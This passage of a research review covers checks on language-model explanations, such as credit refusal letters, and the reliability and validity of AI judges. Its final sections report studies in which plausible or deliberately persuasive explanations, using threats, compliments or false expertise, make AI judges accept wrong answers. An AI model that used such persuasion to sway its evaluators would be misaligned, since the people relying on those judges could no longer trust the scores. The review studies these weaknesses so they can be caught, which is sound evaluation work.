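The researchers tested the method on 60 texts that GPT-4o had written from shuffled attributions, and it flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 texts that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of those eight turned out to be wrong or ambiguous, which left one false alarm among the 53 correct texts.

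*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* used a similar check on 100 texts by a DeepSeek model and found that 31 did not match their SHAP tables, including three of the 20 about German credit applicants. These figures are probably high because the researchers deliberately started from the worst of four batches. Vague wording also made the check difficult. If a text calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", it is unclear which ranks higher.

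Some disagreements are systematic. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four language models tables in which they had reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. The models described between 15% and 31% of the features with the original sign instead of the flipped one, compared with about 4% expected from ordinary errors. They seem to have relied on common sense rather than the table. This is a serious fault in a letter-writing system, because a bank most needs an accurate description of its credit model when that model has learned something strange.

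### Checking claims against axioms

Many explanations come with no table of attributions. In a paper from July 2026, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, instead checked explanations against a list of axioms, statements that the check takes as true. The explanations were market reports that gave reasons for a one-week forecast of the NASDAQ-100 share index. The check works as follows:

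1. A language model breaks the report into claims and puts each one in a standard form, such as "{change} in {subject} caused by {reason}".
2. The researchers write a small set of general and financial axioms in the same form. One of them rules out a sustained rise in interest rates as a cause of higher index prices.
3. A language model receives the axioms and a single claim, and answers "True" if the claim could hold and "False" if it could not.
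4. The probability that the model assigned to its answer serves as a measure of confidence. A confident "False" counts as a contradiction, and an unsure answer counts as ambiguous.

The system can then send contradictory claims back to the model that wrote the report, with an instruction to revise them.

With only the basic prompt, the contradiction rate was 0.087, presumably meaning 8.7% of claims. It fell to 0.065 when the writing model also received short verbal summaries of trends in the data. Adding news summaries (0.086) or sample reports (0.090) made little difference, and all three additions together gave 0.066. Human analysts' reports had the lowest rate, followed by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini, but only five reports were by o3, compared with 100 by GPT-4o mini.

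Mundhra and colleagues also had a judge choose the more persuasive of two reports. It preferred the analysts' reports in 70% of comparisons with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o mini's in 15%. It preferred o3's reports to the analysts' half the time and called the rest ties. As a control, another model paraphrased analysts' reports without changing the content. A sound judge should call most of these pairs ties, but Mundhra and colleagues don't publish how often the judge did. They also don't describe a similar control for the contradiction check, which needs one because a reworded claim could end up in a different standard form and get a different answer.

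A bigger problem is that the check compares each claim with the axioms but never with the other claims. If no axiom mentions inflation, a report could say that inflation rose and that it fell, and both claims would pass. The result measures agreement with textbook economics, which is closer to plausibility than to internal consistency, the name Mundhra and colleagues give it. The axiom about interest rates also holds only if everything else stays the same, a condition that the standard form leaves out.

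A check on causes would probably also miss other kinds of mistake. The system's sample report is dated 29 November 2024 but gives Qualcomm's share price on 5 December as though it were already known. The model had received forecasts along with past prices and apparently presented a forecast as fact.

### Contradictions between explanations

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for pairs of contradictory explanations from a model that decides how two sentences relate and explains its answer. Their program turned one of the model's explanations into its opposite, for example by removing a "not". A second model, trained to work backwards from explanations to inputs, then proposed a new sentence that might lead the first model to give the opposite explanation. The program counted a success only if the first model produced that explanation word for word.

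In one case, the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding. When the second sentence was that a guy was outside in the snow, the model's explanation was "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was only that the guy was outside, the explanation became "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs in 9,824 test cases. About 443 remained after removing duplicates and allowing for unrealistic sentences, a success rate of around 4.5%. Manual searches in three separate experiments found no contradictions, so a bank that only read through a sample of its letters might wrongly conclude that its explanations were consistent.

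Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, improved the search for contradictions by taking opposites from a database of everyday knowledge. On a newer model, the new method found contradictions for 12.88% of test cases in 40 minutes, whereas the old method found them for 2.19% in ten days. Both methods deliberately search for contradictions, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users would see one.

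On a set of common-sense questions, the search found contradictions more often for the model whose explanations people rated higher. That model's explanations scored 0.55 with human raters, and the search found contradictions for 0.95% of its cases, compared with a score of 0.43 and a rate of 0.42% for the other model. Giving the models relevant facts from the database prevented the contradictions in 58% of the affected cases, but it also introduced some new ones.

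### Training a model to be consistent

Suppose a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then says that penguins can't. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to say that penguins can fly. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to fix this kind of inconsistency by further training.

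Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write follow-up questions that the original explanation should settle, and Claude 2 to answer them in line with that explanation. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the results. To measure consistency, they had another language model use each explanation to predict the Llama 2 model's answers to related questions. The score was the share of predictions that were correct.

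| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, four datasets used in training | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Consistency, seven other datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy, four datasets used in training | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, seven other datasets | 66.5% | 68.8% |

Consistency rose on all 11 datasets, but accuracy fell on three of the seven that were new to the model. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

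The method could make a model consistent but wrong, as in the paper's example, "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". A model can become consistent by correcting the general claim or by giving a wrong answer that fits it. The average gains in accuracy suggest that the second outcome wasn't the usual one, but a consistency score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A true reason that doesn't help

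Explanations that are true and coherent but still misleading are the hardest case for any consistency check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model explains that the family's assets exceed the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

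The explanation doesn't contradict itself, it supports the refusal, and it matches the rules. A second letter that cited the home wouldn't contradict it either, because both reasons were true from the start. The fault appears only if someone asks whether this family would get in with fewer assets. Chen and colleagues' measure would detect it if the follow-up questions included that one.

Arunkumar uses an exact test for the fault. For each refusal, a program finds every minimal set of facts that is enough to cause it. The explanation gives the applicant a way to avoid refusal only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every set. In the housing example, the sets are {assets} and {home}, and the explanation cites only assets.

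The study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave a complete and true reason, an applicant who fixed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused. This share ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 79% for Gemma 3 12B. Models did worse when a refusal had more independent reasons. The five frontier models cited enough facts in 99% of refusals with two reasons and in 84% of those with four or more. For the 11 smallest models, the figures were 59% and 12%.

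Arunkumar also prompted three of the smaller models for the exact changes the applicant should make. At least 81% of each model's explanations included a definite change, but making that change would have reversed the decision in only 17% to 21% of cases.

Three judges rated the explanations, and their results depended heavily on the question. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings barely separated adequate explanations from inadequate ones (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether the applicant would succeed after changing the facts cited, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67. A bank with a strong enough judge could therefore improve its checks considerably by asking about the outcome.

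Telling the writing model to name every rule that caused the refusal also raised the share of adequate explanations, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had much room to improve. But US lenders have a reason to keep letters short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which governs refusal notices, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender could follow that advice and still leave out a reason that was enough by itself for a refusal.

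The 37% figure shouldn't be applied directly to credit models. In Arunkumar's rule systems, many facts are each enough for a refusal. A credit model usually adds up evidence, so one large improvement may bring an applicant below the cut-off. A bank that also enforces fixed limits on debt or length of employment would face the same problem as the housing agency.

### Why a contradiction tells more than its absence

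A false explanation can be consistent. A bank that relies on postcode but always cites income in its letters could pass every check except the comparison with the attributions. Language models are good at writing coherent text, so most false letters will probably contain no contradiction.

Passing a consistency check can be weak evidence that a letter is accurate. Suppose 80 of a bank's 100 letters are accurate and 20 are false, and a check finds no contradiction in 78 of the accurate letters and 17 of the false ones. Of the 95 letters that pass, 82% are accurate, barely more than the 80% among all the letters. Of the five that fail, three (60%) are false, compared with 20% of all the letters.

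Chen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation between consistent explanations and correct answers in real data. Across the questions in their seven new datasets, the correlation averaged 0.099 before the training and 0.185 afterwards.

Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one, because two contradictory claims can't both be true. But a failure doesn't show which claim is false, or whether the fault lies in the explanation or the model. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that explains one answer with the claim that a picture contains a dog and another with the claim that the same picture contains no dog. Both explanations may be faithful, because the model may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case the fault lies in the model.

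The argument also assumes that everything the check flags is a real contradiction, but an honest report of mixed evidence can look contradictory when it isn't. "Your long credit history lowered your risk, but the default in it raised your risk" is consistent, although it describes the same credit history as both good and bad. "Debt was the most important factor, but it raised your risk only slightly" can also be true, if every other factor mattered even less.

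*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* describes a system in which the component that checks for coherence and suggests corrections wrongly found a contradiction. The text it was checking called a father's job the most influential factor in a student's result but said that it "slightly" improved the student's chances. The component recommended deleting "slightly". It could also suggest reversing the direction of an effect to fit common sense.

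The system corrected far fewer errors when the coherence component was added. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions without the component reduced the number of texts that disagreed with the attributions from 30 to nine and eight, while adding it left 28 and 25. Part of the difference may come from the stopping rule, because the versions with the component kept revising texts that were already accurate. Even so, rewarding coherence seems to carry the same risk as rewarding plausibility.

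A scorer could check whether two statements can be reconciled before counting them as a contradiction. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) has language models try to reconcile pairs of sentences that people have labelled as contradictory, and a judge decides whether they succeeded. The judge rejected almost all the deliberately bad attempts. A bank could require that the reconciliation be based on the attributions. For example, if debt contributed 0.03 and no other feature more than 0.02, an explanation could consistently call debt the most important factor and say it affected the prediction only slightly.

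## Judge reliability: whether scores repeat and agree with people's

Judge reliability is whether a score stays the same when the run, the wording of the prompt or the judge model changes, since none of these should matter. If a judge gives the same bank refusal letter a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday, at least one of the scores must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right score.

A judge can be perfectly consistent without agreeing with people. For example, it might give every letter a 4, or always prefer the letters loan officers like least. But a judge whose scores change at random between runs can't agree closely with anyone, so *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's own consistency first, and comparing it with people only if it passes.

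### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of letters on which two judges agree, but it flatters them when most letters get the same verdict. Take two judges that each accept 90 of 100 letters:

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A accepts** | 84 | 6 |
| **Judge A rejects** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 letters, which sounds good. But two judges that each accepted 90% of letters at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges have filled:

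$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.33$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance. If the judges had each accepted half the letters and still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76.

Human raters can also have high percent agreement but a much lower kappa. Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, sorted 120 explanations by their structure. They agreed on 96.7% of the explanations for one pair of labels and 91.7% for another, but the kappas were 0.93 and 0.54. In the second case, nearly all the explanations had the same label, so chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement.

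Krippendorff's alpha, which several of the studies below use, also corrects for chance. It works with more than two raters, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Researchers commonly take 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

Another option for scores on a scale is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the letters. If those differences contribute a variance of 0.6 and random error contributes 0.4, the ICC is 0.6.

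Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a constant difference between judges. Suppose judge A gives three letters 5, 4 and 3, and judge B gives them 4, 3 and 2. ICC3, which *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) uses for agreement among language-model raters, normally ignores constant differences, so it would be 1. A version that requires the scores themselves to match gives 0.67, and kappa is −0.29 because the judges never give the same letter the same score. A constant difference is harmless if the bank only wants to rank letters, but with fixed alarm levels like Baviskar's, it could decide whether an alarm goes off.

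### What averaging buys

A bank can reduce random error by scoring each letter several times and taking the mean. To see how much this helps, we can model each score as a stable part, which is the same every time the judge scores that letter, plus a random error. If the stable part has variance T across letters and the error has variance E, the reliability of one score is r = T/(T + E).

If the errors are independent, the mean of K scores has the same stable part, but the variance of its error is only E/K. Its reliability is therefore T/(T + E/K). Dividing the top and bottom by T + E, and multiplying both by K, gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

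$$r_K=\frac{K\,r}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

If one score has a reliability of 0.6, the mean of five has a reliability of 3/3.4, or 0.88. Most of the gain comes from the first few scores. The mean of two has a reliability of 0.75, the mean of three 0.82 and the mean of ten 0.94.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors across repeated runs aren't always. At temperature zero, a judge may return the same score five times, in which case the mean is no more reliable than a single score.

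Averaging also doesn't remove bias. If a judge gives an extra point to every letter that mentions income, the extra point is in all five scores and in their mean. The formula counts that point as part of T, so a consistent mistake can make a judge look more reliable. The same can happen when convincing writing sways a judge.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found this effect in real scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, and its mistakes clustered in certain questions and answers. A standard reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522. It would have averaged 0.470 if the judge had made mistakes at the same rates but independently.

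### A reliability figure also describes the letters

Zhu found that a judge that made no errors would have scored 0.523, almost exactly the same as Claude Haiku 4.5. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed.

The ICC likewise depends on how much the letters vary in quality. The judge with an error variance of 0.4 has a reliability of 0.6 on letters whose quality varies a lot (variance 0.6). On letters that all come from one template (variance 0.1), its reliability is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, although its error variance is the same. Banks tend to use templates, so a low ICC may reflect how similar their letters are more than how noisy the judge is.

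Zhu therefore objects to a rule in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that treats reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and low reliability as a sign that the model can't serve as a judge. Under this rule, the same judge could pass on one set of letters and fail on another. The size of the error in points is easier to interpret. A bank that knows its judge's scores typically vary by half a point between runs can decide whether that is tolerable, however similar its letters are.

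### The same prompt, run again

*Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same items three times. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, agreement across the runs (alpha) was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, which uses summaries, its alpha was close to 0.8.

Repeatability also depended on which quality was being judged. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their coherence ratings well but their fluency ratings poorly.

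Some judges give much more repeatable scores. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), language models scored records of AI agents at work, and alpha across runs was above 0.70 on nearly every measure. It reached 0.934 for efficiency, probably because wasted steps are visible in the record. Scores for logical consistency were noisier, which is a bad sign for the SRI because its judge also scores consistency.

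### The same question in other words

A judge that repeats its scores can still give different ones when someone rewrites the prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges from six providers, using 880 items with human labels and four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, which of two passages is more relevant, which of two answers is better, and how coherent a summary is on a scale from 1 to 5.

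Each judge assessed each item twice under each of two instructions with the same meaning: "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Bellibatlu and colleagues could then subtract ordinary noise from the effect of rewording. If a judge gives the same answer 95% of the time on identical prompts and 85% of the time on reworded ones, rewording has reduced its consistency by 10 percentage points.

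Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the researchers' threshold for a practically important effect. Coherence ratings lost the most agreement, roughly three times as much as the next most affected task. They were still the most affected after the researchers collapsed the five-point scale to two categories, so the number of options does not fully explain the larger loss. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

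This matters for the SRI because its judge also gives a rating rather than choosing between two options. The coherence items came from SummEval, where *Rating Roulette* found that two models repeated their coherence ratings well. The two studies used different sets of judges, but together they suggest that a bank can't rely on repeat runs instead of testing other wordings.

Subtracting the noise can mislead when there is a lot of it. A judge that agrees with itself only 60% of the time on identical prompts might agree 58% of the time on reworded ones. The drop is only two points because the judge was already inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. They saw this problem when they ran a judge inside an agent program instead of calling it directly. The judge became noisier, and its apparent sensitivity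 to wording fell.

Changing a prompt can change the scores a model gives to explanations. In *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, Brassard (2025) had GPT-3.5 rate explanations on eight criteria, then altered the prompt. Adding three meaningless criteria, such as whether the explanation had "quibberfluff", changed 7.4% of the ratings on the real criteria. Putting the instructions after the explanation instead of before it changed 18.3% of the ratings, and changed the overall star rating in 45.8% of cases. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the exact figures no longer matter much, but a bank could easily make the same change to its prompt without thinking it important.

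### A panel that agreed with itself

Using several judge models should cancel errors that only one of them makes. *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) used five: GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-3-mini and a DeepSeek model. The models answered multiple-choice questions, explained their answers and scored all the explanations, including their own, from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and originality. Three people scored 135 of the explanations with the same rubric.

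| | Depth of reasoning | Originality |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the people (alpha) | 0.571 | 0.293 |
| Agreement among the judges (alpha) | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Rank correlation between people and judges | −0.016 | −0.011 |

On depth of reasoning, the judges agreed with one another more than the people did, but their scores were unrelated to the people's. Averaging five judges' scores would have raised reliability to about 0.92 by the Spearman-Brown formula, if 0.694 is the reliability of one judge, but the average would still have measured something other than what the people were rating.

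Brom and colleagues suggest that the two groups used the scale differently, but that can't fully explain the result, because a uniformly stricter group would still rank the explanations in the same order. A correlation this close to zero is odd when each group ranks explanations fairly consistently, and a mistake in matching the two sets of scores would produce the same pattern. The models were also small or old by current standards, so the result needs to be repeated with better ones. Still, it shows that agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

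### How well judges match people on explanations

Brassard's study has the most human ratings. Its dataset, ACORN, contains 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions, each rated by five crowdworkers on the eight criteria. Brassard replaced one randomly chosen worker with a language model and checked whether agreement fell. The average alpha was 0.570 with five people and 0.587 when GPT-4o replaced one of them. Most of the larger models did about as well, while Gemma 2 lowered agreement slightly. The test is a little easy to pass, because only four of the ten pairs of raters in each group include the model.

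The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the workers' majority ratings averaged about 0.72. It was 0.90 for whether the explanation contrasted the possible answers, but only 0.46 for whether it contained unnecessary information.

A correlation of 0.72 is closer to human performance than it sounds, because a single person would not match the majority perfectly either. For the overall star rating, alpha among the workers was 0.613, so the mean of five workers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.89. One more worker with the same reliability would be expected to correlate with that mean at about √(0.613 × 0.89), or 0.74. GPT-4o's correlation with the majority was 0.76, so it was about as good as one ordinary crowdworker.

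Brassard also tested GPT-4o and other models as extra raters. Adding a model to two workers slightly raised the correlation between their majority vote and the vote of all five workers, to about 0.83. Adding a third worker instead raised it to 0.89. This comparison favours the third worker because that worker's ratings were part of the five-person vote.

Results are worse on tasks that need an expert rather than a crowdworker. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. For each of ten cases, two automatic methods and a legal expert separately picked out the passages that supported finding a violation, producing 30 documents in total. A second expert judged whether the passages in each document supported that finding and whether they were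 sufficient to establish it. Three language models then answered the same questions.

The highest kappa was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 on sufficiency. By the usual convention this is only fair agreement, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 (almost no agreement) to 0.71 (substantial agreement). Gemma 2 did worse than chance on whether the passages supported the outcome, with a kappa of −0.23, although its interval included zero.

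The judges sometimes agreed much more closely with one another than with the expert. When Namazov and colleagues gave them sample cases with formally worded comments, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. A bank that used these two models to check each other would have been wrongly reassured by their agreement.

All three were open models released in 2023 or 2024, so a stronger judge might do better. Andersson and Wang used Claude Opus 4.7, a much more recent model, to compare 12 pairs of explanations of computer code and software requirements. Ten people rated the six code pairs and ten others rated the six requirements pairs. Across six criteria, the judge matched the most common human verdict in 19 of 36 comparisons for code and 28 of 36 for requirements. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.22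 for code and 0.62 for requirements.

The judge found fewer differences between explanations than people did. It rated the two explanations in every pair equally clear, whereas people preferred one for clarity in all six code pairs. It also rated every pair 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity, but the human averages ranged from 3.0 to 3.9. Baviskar's judge has a similar task, scoring how consistent two explanations are, so its scores may also be higher than people's. Twelve pairs are too few to be sure, and Andersson and Wang had chosen them for being relatively dissimilar.

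### When the experts disagree

How much a judge's agreement with people tells us depends on how reliable the people's ratings are. Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts write guidelines together while working through twelve trial decisions. When the experts then rated individual passages in other cases, their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for passages from one automatic method and 0.53 for the other. The main comparison used only one expert's opinion, so it is unclear whether a kappa of 0.40 is poor or about what another lawyer would have achieved.

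A judge "within the human range" may not be very good if that range is wide. In ACORN, the workers agreed closely on which answer an explanation supported (alpha 0.87) but much less on whether it was well written (0.37). Falling within the human range therefore means more for the first question than for the second, where a judge could differ from most of the workers and still be within it.

If raters disagree because they are careless, adding more raters will help, for the same reason that averaging a judge's scores helps. If they disagree because some are stricter than others, the bank can adjust for that. In ACORN, the strictest worker gave 2.66 stars on average and the most lenient gave 3.72.

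Raters sometimes have different standards. One loan officer may think a good letter gives a single clear reason, while another wants every reason that mattered. If the first scores a letter 5 and the second scores it 1, the average is 3, a score neither officer gave. A judge that learns to predict the average will hide this disagreement, so the bank would do better to decide what its letters are for and put that in the rubric.

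Getting a judge to imitate a particular rater is difficult. Brassard tried this by giving GPT-4o up to 200 examples of one worker's ratings. After 200 examples from the most lenient worker, the model gave five stars to an explanation that the worker had given one star. The explanation ended "Work is used for dirty house."

A bank can measure the judge's accuracy without human ratings when a question has a right answer, such as whether a letter names the feature with the largest attribution. Human ratings are most useful for qualities such as clarity, where the bank wants to know how readers react.

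### Why use a judge at all

Human rating is expensive and slow. ACORN needed 140,000 individual ratings. In the court study, each expert took about an hour to rate one decision during training, and Namazov and colleagues put the cost of the expert work on ten cases at thousands of euros. A bank that sends thousands of letters a month can have people read only a sample.

People's scoring can also change as they work. Brom and colleagues shuffled the order of their explanations because raters may be unsure of the rubric at first, more lenient once they know it and tired by the end. A language model doesn't get tired, but its scores may shift if the provider updates it, so the bank should record the exact version and repeat its checks after every change.

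Based on ACORN's results, a good model can replace one ordinary rater in scoring many qualities of an explanation. This evidence is enough to justify using a model to compare two letter-writing systems over hundreds of letters, where random errors largely cancel out. It gives much less support for acting on a single letter's score, and the court study gives no support for replacing an expert.

### Checks before relying on a judge

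A bank can find out most of what it needs to know about its own judge with four checks:

1. **Repeat the scoring.** Score about 100 letters five times each with the prompt and settings that the bank will use. Report the typical difference between runs in points, as well as the ICC and how much the letters' scores vary.
2. **Reword the prompt.** Write two or three versions and run each one twice, so that noise can be separated from the effect of wording. Someone should confirm that the versions really ask the same question. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier edition of their benchmark partly because one version reversed the meaning of "yes", which made every judge look inconsistent.
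3. **Try a judge from another provider.** Models from one provider often share training data and methods, so they may share mistakes too. Letters on which the judges disagree are good candidates for a person to read, but agreement between them is not proof that they are right.
4. **Have people rate a sample.** At least two people should rate each letter independently, so that the bank can compare the judge's agreement with theirs. Thirty letters are too few. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many, so 120 documents would still have left the court study's best kappa uncertain by about 0.17 either way.

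The sample that people rate should include bad letters, some with deliberate mistakes. If almost every letter is good, a judge that accepts everything will look accurate. When Brassard edited explanations to make true statements false, GPT-4 changed its verdict on factual correctness in only 61% of cases.

The bank should also count false acceptances and false rejections separately. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. With figures like these, the bank would know that its judge was too lenient and which rubric lines to rewrite first.

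## Judge validity: whether a convincing explanation misleads the judge

Judge validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A judge can be consistent without being valid. Suppose a bank asks a judge to score how faithfully its letters describe the credit model, but the judge responds to length, giving a 2 to letters under 50 words, a 3 to letters of 50 to 100 and a 5 to anything longer. Each letter would get the same score on every run, but the scores would measure length instead of faithfulness.

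Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, put the difference in terms of error. Random error makes scores unreliable, while systematic error, which pushes them the same way every time, makes them invalid. They argue that researchers adopted language models as judges before establishing that the scores were valid, and they use a list of seven kinds of validity from the social sciences. For a judge that is supposed to rate faithfulness, a bank could ask (the questions are illustrations):

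| Kind of validity | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look sensible? |
| Content | Do they cover all of faithfulness, including the order of the reasons and the direction of each effect? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with another measure, such as a comparison with the attributions? |
| Discriminant | Do they stay the same when only some other quality changes, such as fluency? |
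| Predictive | Do applicants who act on high-scoring letters succeed more often when they reapply? |
| Hypothesis | Do they confirm what the bank already knows, such as that letters with planted mistakes are worse? |
| Consequential | What happens once people start using the scores? |

Early studies of judges mostly tested convergent validity by correlating the judges' scores with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that what the ratings measure is often not clearly defined. Of three papers they examined that had judges rate the fluency of summaries in SummEval, one gave no definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and one used the original definition but called the opposite of fluency "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. They also cite evidence that judges mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. A judge that scored a false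 explanation as highly faithful because it sounded reasonable would similarly be confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

### Fixed answers, changing explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether an explanation can sway a judge that has the evidence. They used 14 judges from five model families and 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke mistakes. Each judge received the image, the question and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

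They then gave the judge the same image, question and answer with an explanation added. There were three kinds:

- **Plain justification:** GPT-5.4 mini wrote 80 to 100 words on why this was the answer.
- **Chain of thought:** the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written while producing the answer.
- **Deliberate persuasion:** a rewritten version of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as threats, compliments or expert endorsement.

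The main results come from 180 of the questions, of which GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 wrongly. Averaged over the 14 judges, the rejection rates were:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain justifications, 13.8 with chains of thought and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. On average, persuasive techniques added nothing, and the most rhetorical ones worked no better than the least rhetorical. An ordinary letter could therefore mislead a judge even if nobody meant it to.

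The explanations also overturned some confident verdicts. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was filler.

Some of this might be sensible deference. The judges could answer only 52.1% of the main questions themselves, so they had some reason to trust an explanation that seemed competent. But deference is unlikely to explain all of it, because the effect also appeared on the other 70 questions, which were easy enough that the judges answered 93.2% of them correctly. On these questions, the judges rejected about 84% of the deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and about 77% with a persuasive one. The effect was smaller than on the main questions, but it persisted even in a judge that had answered every question correctly.

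### More lenient, but hardly more discerning

The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so it isn't obvious from the rates whether explanations made them worse at the task or just less strict. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions from wrong answers form one bell curve, those from right answers form another further up the scale, and the judge accepts everything above a cut-off.

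The distance between the two curves, d′, measures how well the judge tells right from wrong. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means a more lenient judge. Cai and colleagues calculate both from the rejection rates for wrong answers (W) and right answers (R):

$$d'=z(W)-z(R),\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W)+z(R)]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. The mean rates give:

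| | z(W) | z(R) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges became more lenient but hardly more discerning. Their cut-off moved by 0.38 standard deviations, while the distance between the curves grew by less than 0.08. Cai and colleagues calculated c and d′ for each judge and then averaged them, which gives slightly different figures. c fell by 0.39, and d′ rose by 0.04, a rise they could not distinguish from no change.

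Most of this effect is not visible in overall accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% without explanations to about 56.5% with plain justifications. With justifications, an average judge correctly rejected about 29 of the 96 wrong answers, down from about 41, but correctly accepted about 73 of the 84 right answers, up from about 64. The nine correct verdicts gained offset most of the 12 lost.

If nine out of ten answers had been right, the same rejection rates would have raised accuracy from 73% to 82%. At a bank whose letters are mostly accurate, the judge's accuracy could therefore improve even as it accepted more inaccurate letters. The leniency could also mislead a bank comparing two letter-writing systems if one writes more convincingly.

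### Empty text, borrowed text and two exceptions

Cai and colleagues used two controls to find out what made the judges lenient. Filler that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. An explanation borrowed from a different question in the same field made all 14 judges stricter, and on average they rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones.

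So the leniency came from text that supported the particular answer, not from extra words alone. The borrowed explanations also show that the judges' verdicts on the answer partly reflected the quality of the explanation. This is a separate fault, because the judges' only task was to decide whether the answer matched the image, and an irrelevant explanation doesn't make a right answer wrong.

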